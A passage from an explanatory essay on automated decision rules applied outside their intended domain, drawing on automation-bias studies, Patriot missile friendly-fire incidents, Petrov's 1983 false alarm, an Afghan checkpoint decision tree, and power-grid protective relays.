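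In another result that Dawes reported, researchers fitted a weighted sum to the judges' own grade predictions, so that it copied their policy as closely as such a formula could. The copy scored 0.50, while the judges scored 0.33. People get tired, or give a cue more weight one day than another, and the copy leaves out this inconsistency. So when an organisation codes a rule that its staff have been applying, it may lose their ability to spot exceptions, but it also removes their inconsistency.

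William Grove and colleagues compared human judgment with mechanical prediction in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. On average, mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. The judges' experience made little difference. People did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person concerned. This counts against the idea that people do better by noticing exceptions, since an interview is where you would expect to hear about an exception such as a broken leg.

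This is strong evidence, and it rules out any general claim that people apply rules better than machines do. It is weaker evidence about cases outside a rule's domain, as are Gigerenzer and Brighton's comparisons. Average accuracy also barely reflects rare cases. If one case in a thousand is a broken leg, a person who catches every one gains a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy and loses far more than that through ordinary inconsistency.

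### When overrides help

One compromise is to let the formula decide but have a person override it when she knows a decisive fact that it leaves out. Whether this works depends on how often she thinks she has found such a fact.

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied fifteen firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, but those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had been overriding the test mainly because they had information it did not capture, their hires should have stayed longer.

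Overrides look better in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), a study by Robert Fildes and colleagues. It covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust their software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse, probably because people made large changes when they knew of something specific, such as a lost customer, and small ones because they felt they ought to contribute. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, probably because of optimism.

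Kahneman's experiments stressed people's errors, while Gary Klein had spent his career studying skilled intuition in people like fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle when each of them was right. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the environment contains regular cues and people have had a real opportunity to learn them, which requires prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often work in such conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't.

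The same two conditions separate useful overrides from harmful ones. Everyone knows that a broken leg will probably keep someone from going out for the evening, and a neighbour who wrongly skips watering a plant will see it wilt within days. A manager who rejects an applicant never learns how that applicant would have done, so she can keep making the same mistake for her whole career.

Schauer reached a similar position about law. He argues that following rules faithfully produces some unjust or silly results, but that officials who are allowed to depart from a rule whenever it looks silly will sometimes misjudge what is silly. His example is a police officer who is convinced that tapping a particular phone without a court order would prevent serious crimes and harm nobody. Even if she is right, Schauer would not let her decide, partly because other officers would use that power badly and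 partly because revising the rule is somebody else's job. Both reasons can apply to an automated rule, so it is not always a fault that a system's operators cannot override it.

### Experts who stop looking

Even where overrides would help, the people allowed to make them may have stopped looking for exceptions. Scott Alexander describes this in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A security guard hears noises at night, and every time it's the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. A doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing is right nearly as often, but misses the two or three who have cancer.

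In another of Alexander's stories, a queen wants warning of a volcano that has a one in a thousand chance of erupting in any year. Some of her advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm, while others always say that the volcano is not erupting. Suppose a careful adviser would detect nine eruptions out of ten and gives a false alarm in one quiet year out of a hundred. She is right in about 99.0 percent of years, compared with 99.9 percent for an adviser who never looks. There is a 97 percent chance that the volcano will not erupt during a thirty-year career, in which case the careful adviser never gets to show that her method is better. If the queen promotes advisers on their record, she will therefore promote the ones who never look.

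This complicates the point about feedback, because the advisers get a clear result every year and still learn the wrong lesson. Nearly all their feedback comes from ordinary cases. Alexander adds that asking more experts doesn't help if they are all secretly using the same rule. When ten experts agree, the queen becomes more certain, even though any one of them could have told her the same thing.

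These stories are simplified parables, not data. *Rock is Strong*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that the story of the guard assumes his only purpose is to detect robberies and respond to them. A guard might also deter robbers just by sitting there, which a rock would not. But the parables still raise a practical question for anyone about to code an expert's rule, which is whether the expert is still examining each case. Automation removes only the attention the expert was actually giving, so if the doctor already says "it's nothing" to everyone, a program that prints the same words will miss no more cancers than she does.

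### Whether a supervisor puts it back

Most organisations that automate a rule keep a person to oversee it, making the same assumption that McCarthy made about MYCIN's physicians. The main reason to doubt that this is enough is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission, since it is easy to give people a wrong answer and see whether they follow it.

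In one such experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the images looked. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
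|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but part of it is not bias. The left-hand column includes any help the correct suggestions gave, so the radiologists might not have scored 80 percent on their own. The sessions were also simulated, with no patients waiting for the result. Even so, the most experienced readers, who resisted the wrong suggestions best, still got fewer than half of those images right.

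*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner measure because its participants worked alone first. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in front of them. They did better overall with the system, but they also replaced correct answers with wrong ones it had suggested, at a rate of about 7 percent. An earlier review found similar rates, of 6 to 11 percent, in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

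In their final estimates, the experts gave the system's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown. They also note that moving about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational. The same habit probably produced both the overall improvement and the 7 percent. A supervisor who gives a good system's advice a lot of weight is usually behaving sensibly, but will be misled when the advice is wrong.

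The evidence on whether training helps is mixed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did so. The group whose suggestions included serious errors that the researchers had inserted scored significantly lower than the group given correct suggestions. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, gives average scores of 84.9 percent for the group with correct suggestions and 73.3 percent for the other, which had errors in three of the six cases.

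This comparison is also with correct advice, so the gap does not prove that the second group would have done better without ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a different simulation in which wrong advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below their unaided level.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, wrong advice from the algorithm led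 the young civilians to switch to the wrong answer in 18.2 percent of trials and the cadets in 8.3 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of trials against 4.6), as good supervisors should, while the description made little difference to the civilians. It is less clear whether military training explains the difference. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task in the practice rounds, although the researchers adjusted for that.

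Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is weaker evidence of excessive overriding than it looks, because the figure appears to include everyone who kept their first answer after hearing correct advice, even those whose first answer was already correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, provides better evidence of excessive distrust. Ten of the studies described over-reliance or related biases, but others found that clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake even though it was performing as well as expected.

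People supervise a system less effectively when it is hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide in a few seconds, but supervisors of real systems often have no guide and no time, as the operators of Patriot missile batteries found in 2003. Supervisors also cannot rely on feeling unsure when the system is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision aid made the correct diagnosis 62.5 percent of the time when the aid was right and 40.0 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not reflect this difference.

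None of these experiments isolates advice that is wrong because a rule was applied outside its domain. Such advice could be easier to spot than an ordinary error, as with the plastic fern, or harder, as when the base rate changes and each case looks normal. An earlier finding suggests that supervisors will be badly prepared for it. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make significantly more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Supervisors experience the same constant accuracy with a rule that has worked for years inside its domain.

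### How far the argument holds

The conclusion was only that a rule *can* do worse when a machine applies it, and that still holds. A particular rule will do worse if it loses more on exceptions than it gains from consistency, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a rule is applied to a thousand cases, one of which is an exception. Experts applying it by hand make 230 mistakes on the ordinary cases but catch the exception. The coded rule is more consistent and makes only 200 ordinary mistakes, but it misses the exception. If an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and missing the exception does *c* units, the experts do 230 units of harm and the coded rule does 200 + *c*, so the coded rule does worse whenever *c* is above 30. It is hard to think of an exception that harmful when predicting students' grades, but missing one when deciding whether to fire a missile could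 do far more harm than that.

Now add a supervisor who catches the exception with probability *q* and spoils *w* ordinary cases through needless overrides. The expected harm becomes

200 + *w* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

With *c* at 100 and *w* at 10, a supervisor who catches half the exceptions reduces the harm from the unsupervised rule's 300 to 260, which is still worse than the experts. One who catches nine in ten reduces it to 220, which is better than the experts. The experiments suggest that catching nine in ten requires a quick way to check the answer and enough time to use it. Abstention, where the system passes unusual cases to a person, is one way to provide both, if the system can tell which cases are unusual.

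The calculation also makes a favorable assumption about how well the experts catch exceptions. If they have become like Alexander's doctor and catch only one exception in ten, their expected harm is 230 + 90 = 320, which is higher than even the unsupervised machine's. So before developers code a rule, they need to find out how often the people using it have set it aside, and how often those people were right to.

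## Military cases: air defence, missile warning and checkpoints

When an air defence system's rules miss an exception, people can die within a minute or two, and the crew has no longer than that to catch the error. The American Patriot system is the best-documented example. It launches missiles at hostile aircraft and incoming missiles, and its computer uses coded rules to classify whatever the radar is tracking. Scott McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) summarises a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, on Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three people aboard them.

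### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The RAF's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Its findings appear in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

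The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado. Their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft automatically answer with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement permitted.

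Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An anti-radiation missile descends towards its target radar, and a landing aircraft can descend in much the same way. ZG710 matched the missile profile while following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. The people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

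The profile was easy to match because its criteria were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broader criteria cover more kinds of missile but also match more aircraft. In Iraq this put coalition aircraft at greater risk for little benefit, since much of the extra breadth covered missiles that nobody expected the Iraqis to fire.

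The other cue, a missing IFF reply, is supposed to mean that an aircraft isn't friendly, but it can also mean that its equipment is broken. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the IFF replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that might not show in the cockpit. The crew had procedures for flying without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed.

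Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler one, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the Tornado might not have answered in Mode 1 either if its set had lost power.

The Patriot crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that the wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. This was a case of Meehl's broken leg, except that the people meant to notice the decisive fact could not see it.

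The board named eight contributory factors. Besides the criteria, the routing, the isolation and the IFF faults on both sides, it listed the rules of engagement, misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF, and the battery's firing doctrine and training. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real, and their training had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

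In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) name three things operators need for meaningful control: an understanding of how the system picks targets and where it is weak, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to question the system's output. The crew that fired on ZG710 had very little of any of these.

By the working test in the first section, this looks like a rule used outside its intended domain. The computer measured the descent correctly and the silence was real, but criteria meant to catch missiles were applied to an airliner-like descent into a busy friendly base. But *Machine Failing*, an article on the part software plays in military accidents, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that operational testing had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem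 or included it in the operators' training. If the rule made this mistake in tests meant to represent ordinary use, it was partly a bad rule inside its domain too. Either way, the case supports Wimsatt's claim that a heuristic's errors are predictable, because the testers had found this one before it killed anyone.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. They apparently wanted a second look before each shot, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The computer could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but no missile could launch until somebody brought a launcher back to "ready".

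In early April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending, according to Hawley, only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a new type that uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, it destroyed a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

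Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* adds that when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. This case belongs with the failures caused by many copies of a system acting together. It doesn't fit the working test neatly, because the reading was wrong, as with the corroded probe in the greenhouse. But replacing a radar would not have helped, since each may have worked properly alone. A trial with a single battery would not have revealed the problem.

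The director's order to bring the launchers to ready would have been a sensible precaution if an operator had to authorise each shot, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. Hawley says the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the missile after launch, which Hawley considers unfair and a product of hindsight. The standby rule was introduced to restore human judgement to the process, but it did so only if the person remembered how the automation worked.

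Between the two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, causing no casualties. Pilots had come to fear airspace covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The system's errors were changing how pilots behaved, which created a new risk that they would fire on friendly batteries.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if the Iraqis had fired another, the order might have led to more deaths than the fault it was meant to correct.

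### A mode built for nuclear war

Hawley traces these losses to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. The mode was so different from the rest of the system that he once asked an engineer at the main contractor where its logic had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer did nearly everything.

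Moving that logic to Patriot took it out of its domain in three ways.

- **The base rate changed.** In a nuclear attack, most of what Safeguard tracked would have been hostile. In 2003, by the Defense Science Board's count, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and outnumbered enemy aircraft by 4,000 to 1, so even a very accurate rule would have flagged mostly friends.
- **The costs changed.** Wasting an interceptor matters little when the alternative is a nuclear explosion. A mistaken Patriot launch can kill a friendly crew.
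- **The cues became less reliable.** Patriot works in lower airspace, which is more cluttered, and Hawley says that mistakes in classifying and identifying tracks are much more likely there.

Checking that the inputs were in range might not have caught any of this, because 18,000 feet is well within the altitudes at which Patriot is supposed to work.

The story of the mode's origin rests on one conversation. It concerns the logic for controlling engagements, which is separate from the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, so it explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves. Hawley had also warned the Army about automation in 1992, so he has some interest in having been right. But his case doesn't depend on the engineer's remark. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, he took part in studies which suggested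 that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats because its rules were too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army initially told units not to use it.

Crews went beyond this written limit in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq fired Scuds, crude ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews had to switch to automatic mode. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very pleased with Patriot and, in Hawley's view, far too trusting of automatic mode. It then reduced crews' training and experience.

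Hawley thinks the automatic mode is clearly needed against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, but he wants crews who know when to distrust it. After 2003, the Army added similar incidents to its training and showed operators how to query a classification. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, the same kinds of mistakes were still occurring in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

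### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot air defence system's deadliest failure came on 25 February 1991, when a battery did not fire at a Scud that then hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

To follow a target, Patriot predicts where it will appear next and processes only the radar returns from a small region around that point, called the *range gate*. The prediction depends on the target's velocity and the time of the last radar detection. The internal clock counts tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer has to convert the count into seconds. Its registers held only 24 bits, or binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion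 lost a little precision. The loss grew with the count, at about 0.0034 seconds for every hour since the system was switched on. The gate then moved away from the target by

shift = clock error × target speed

The table gives GAO's figures for a Scud. The last column applies the same clock error to an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift for a Scud (metres) | Shift for an aircraft (metres) |
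|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 46 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 230 |

Once the system had been running for about 20 hours, a Scud would fall outside the gate and the system could not track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

This can reasonably be called a programming error, since the computer looked for the missile in the wrong place and the Army fixed the problem by changing the code. But Patriot's designers had meant it for Europe, where it would face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour and stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the gate for an aircraft at that speed would have been about nine metres off. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at around 3,750 miles an hour, so both the operating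 time and the target speed in the formula were outside their intended range.

One test is whether staying within the domain would have prevented the failure. It would not have helped with the mistyped watering rule, which failed even on tomatoes. The Patriot code would have kept tracking Scuds if the crew had restarted the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. So the failure at Dhahran is better described as the use of an approximation beyond its range, even though better code would have removed the limit.

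The Army had known about the problem for two weeks before the attack, so this description doesn't excuse it. Israeli units had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders avoided doing because they feared it would cause a shutdown. On 11 February, the Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 percent, which would take 20 hours at that rate. Army officials did not do that calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users were not running their systems for so long. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

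Running time is also the easiest kind of limit to check automatically. The computer could not identify a descending aircraft as friendly, but it tracked roughly how long it had been switched on, so an on-screen message after eight hours would have been enough to alert the operators.

### Petrov's rule

Unlike Patriot's crews, who trusted a machine that was wrong, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is famous for distrusting one. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the country's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. It later emerged that the satellites' sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

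Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also thought the satellite system was unreliable, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. His remark about the five missiles relied on the rule of thumb that a real attack will be large. This rule used the number of missiles, which the alarm did not take into account and which Petrov had reason to think was informative.

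The evidence for all this is thin. The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and Petrov's reasoning is known mainly from what he said years later, when he knew he had been right. By his own account, he was far from certain at the time. He had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported the attack as real, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody can say whether he prevented a war.

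Petrov's rule could have failed, too, because it was about deliberate, all-out attacks. It would have been wrong about an accidental launch, a small strike against the Soviet leadership, or a large attack that the satellites had only begun to detect. It could also have failed to catch a false alarm. In 1979, American missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. *Machine Failing* attributes this false alert to a coincidence of unlikely events, including the insertion of data from a training tape. An officer relying on Petrov's rule would have found that alarm convincing because the reported attack was large.

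Petrov was able to override the warning because he could count the missiles, compare the satellite data with another source, and take a few minutes to decide. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a single track, had no second source, and had been told to trust the system. Counting would not have helped them, because one anti-radiation missile is enough to destroy a radar. Petrov's case doesn't show that people in general should overrule warning systems, because an officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reason would have had the same evidence.

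### A checkpoint rule built for its domain

Military organisations should not always replace simple rules with more elaborate judgement. *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, by Keller and Katsikopoulos, describes a case where a simple rule might have saved many people. Soldiers at checkpoints, in convoys and on patrol in Afghanistan had to decide whether an approaching vehicle carried a suicide bomber. NATO gave them a five-step scale of force, running from shouted warnings through warning shots to lethal fire, but almost no guidance on when to move up it.

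The researchers analysed 1,060 incident reports from 2004 to 2009 published by WikiLeaks. In 1,053 of them, the people in the vehicle were not hostile, and soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The other seven were successful suicide attacks. The soldiers seemed to use one cue, whether the vehicle complied by slowing down, stopping or moving aside. They nearly always escalated when a vehicle did not comply, and stopped escalating as soon as it did.

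Keller and Katsikopoulos had already built an alternative, a *fast-and-frugal tree*, from military publications and interviews with German instructors and soldiers with combat experience. The tree is a sequence of questions in which at least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision.

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as civilian.
2. If there is only one, is the vehicle complying? If not, treat it as hostile.
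3. If it is complying, is there any other sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat it as hostile. If not, treat it as civilian.

The first question is based on reasoning as well as experience. People willing to carry out suicide attacks are valuable to insurgents, and putting two in one car would waste one of them. The question also makes the tree quick, since it settled 84 percent of the cases by itself.

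| Vehicle | Number of civilian vehicles | Classed as hostile by the tree | Casualties caused by soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, not complying | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, complying, no other sign | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, complying, other sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1,053** | **78** | **204** |

Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties by more than 60 percent, from 204 to 78. They designed it before they obtained the reports, so they could not have fitted it to these cases. This makes the test much fairer than most retrospective tests.

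The two totals measure different things, however. The 204 are people whom soldiers actually hurt, while the 78 are civilians whom the tree would have called hostile. Soldiers might have stopped some of those 78 without hurting them. But people in vehicles that the tree called civilian could still have been hurt. The 733 incidents that went no further than a warning shot caused 33 casualties. If soldiers had still fired warning shots at all 975 vehicles that the tree cleared, and hurt people at the same rate, there would have been about 44 more casualties. The total would then be 122, a reduction of 40 percent. This rough estimate suggests that the benefit could be much smaller than 60 percent and still be well worth having.

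The tree would also have spread the harm differently. Nearly all the gain comes from vehicles with several occupants. Among lone drivers who failed to comply, there were 10 casualties, whereas the tree would have made 74 hostile classifications. Some of those drivers presumably had bad brakes or had not seen the signal.

The reports give little evidence of how well the tree would have protected the soldiers. The seven reports of attacks don't record whether the vehicles complied or showed any other sign of a threat, so nobody can run the tree on them. Each mentions only one attacker, which fits the tree's first question. But even if a third of all attack vehicles carried two people, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all seven carried only one. The reports also omit every encounter in which soldiers went no further than a first warning, so nobody can tell how many of those drivers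 the tree would have wrongly called hostile.

Seven attacks are too few to train a statistical model, so the researchers had good reason to rely on expert knowledge and a simple rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument about small samples supports this choice. The tree's domain is narrow, however, and its makers are fairly explicit about it. The tree covers vehicles but not people on foot, and it suits a country where most cars carry several people. In a city full of commuters driving alone, the first question would clear far fewer cars.

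Insurgents could also defeat the tree by putting a second person in the car. Keller and Katsikopoulos acknowledge this and say that users could adapt the tree to the new data. The first such data would probably come from a successful attack, and soldiers at other checkpoints would need to hear about it quickly. If a camera system applied the tree at every checkpoint, attackers who found a way past one could use it at all the others.

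### Decision support without a clear scope

The checkpoint tree is used to answer one question about one kind of object, but military software is moving towards tools that are harder to describe. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) recounts how decision-support systems began in the 1970s with intricate decision trees, while developers now increasingly train them on data. The two approaches can be combined. Palantir says its MetaConstellation platform uses machine-learning models to detect objects in satellite images and other data, then notifies users when conditions they have defined are met. Each condition is a coded rule that depends on learned rules for its cues. A user may know exactly when she wants an alert but not which images the model was trained on to recognise a tank.

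*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to begin with *scope*, meaning how well defined a system's proper and improper uses are. One example of a tool with a clear scope uses an image to work out which areas an observer at a given point, such as a sniper, can see. Developers can test that tool thoroughly, and users are unlikely to mistake it for something else.

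Probasco and colleagues worry most about assistants based on large language models, though they don't object to language models as such. Some early demonstrations presented an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone. The researchers expect operators to push these assistants into tasks that nobody has tested. Operators talk to an assistant in ordinary language, which makes it feel like a human companion and lets them leave the tested tasks just by asking another question.

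Even a system with a clear task may be used in a setting that differs in some important way from the one it was trained on, which the team call a *context shift*. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. One that judges the mood of social media posts in one dialect of Arabic may misread another. Operators don't always notice when performance gets worse, so the team recommend testing under varied conditions and telling users where the system does poorly. They are more sceptical of predictions about human behaviour than of those based on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. Their paper reviews advertised products and known weaknesses of machine learning, so it gives reasons for caution but no failure rates for systems in use.

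Better decision support could prevent some of the accidents described above. A system that combined data from several radars might have shown the isolated Patriot crew that ZG710 was friendly. But people still have to notice what such a system shows them, as the case of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* illustrates. On 22 December 2024, the ship fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking the carrier group. According to Janes, the group had just spent several hours defending itself against real missiles and drones.

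The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. In a statement, the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" from others on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. These are failings of people and organisations, so although the case resembles the loss of the Tornado, it is weak evidence about machine classification and better evidence about supervision. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's first sign that something was seriously wrong came when its lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact previously identified as a missile.

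## Engineering cases: grid relays, a spacecraft damage model and driver assistance

A short circuit on a high-voltage power line can wreck equipment in far less than the minute or so a Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire, so electricity companies use devices called *protective relays* to disconnect lines automatically. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, relays in Ohio and Michigan disconnected several lines that were overloaded but had no short circuit. Problems that had been confined to northeastern Ohio grew into a blackout across eight American states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected about 50 million people.

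### Why an overloaded line can look like a short circuit

A *distance relay* at one end of a line measures the voltage and current, then divides the voltage by the current to get the *apparent impedance*, in ohms. This is normally high because the current has to pass through the equipment that customers have switched on. A short circuit lets the current bypass that equipment, leaving little except the wire to impede it, so the impedance drops. The closer the fault is to the relay, the less wire the current passes through and the lower the impedance.

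Engineers usually give such a relay three zones. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line, and the relay trips the line at once if a fault occurs there. Zone 2 reaches a little past the far end of the line, and the relay waits a fraction of a second before tripping. Zone 3 reaches across the next line, and the relay waits a second or more. This gives the equipment on the next line time to clear a fault there. If it fails, the relay acts as a backup and disconnects its own line, which cuts off the current from that side.

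The cue for zone 3 is therefore a fairly low impedance that lasts for more than a second, and it stands for a distant short circuit. The trouble is that "fairly low" can overlap with what a heavily loaded line produces. If *V* is the voltage between two of the line's three conductors, *I* the current in each and *S* the power the line carries, then

S = √3 × V × I and Z = V / (√3 × I), so Z = V² / S

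The impedance falls as power rises or voltage drops, and it varies with the square of the voltage. The figures below are illustrative and assume a 345-kilovolt line, with power in megavolt-amperes (MVA).

| Power carried | Voltage | Apparent impedance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MVA | 100% | 119 ohms |
| 1,000 MVA | 85% | 86 ohms |
| 1,500 MVA | 100% | 79 ohms |
| 1,500 MVA | 85% | 57 ohms |

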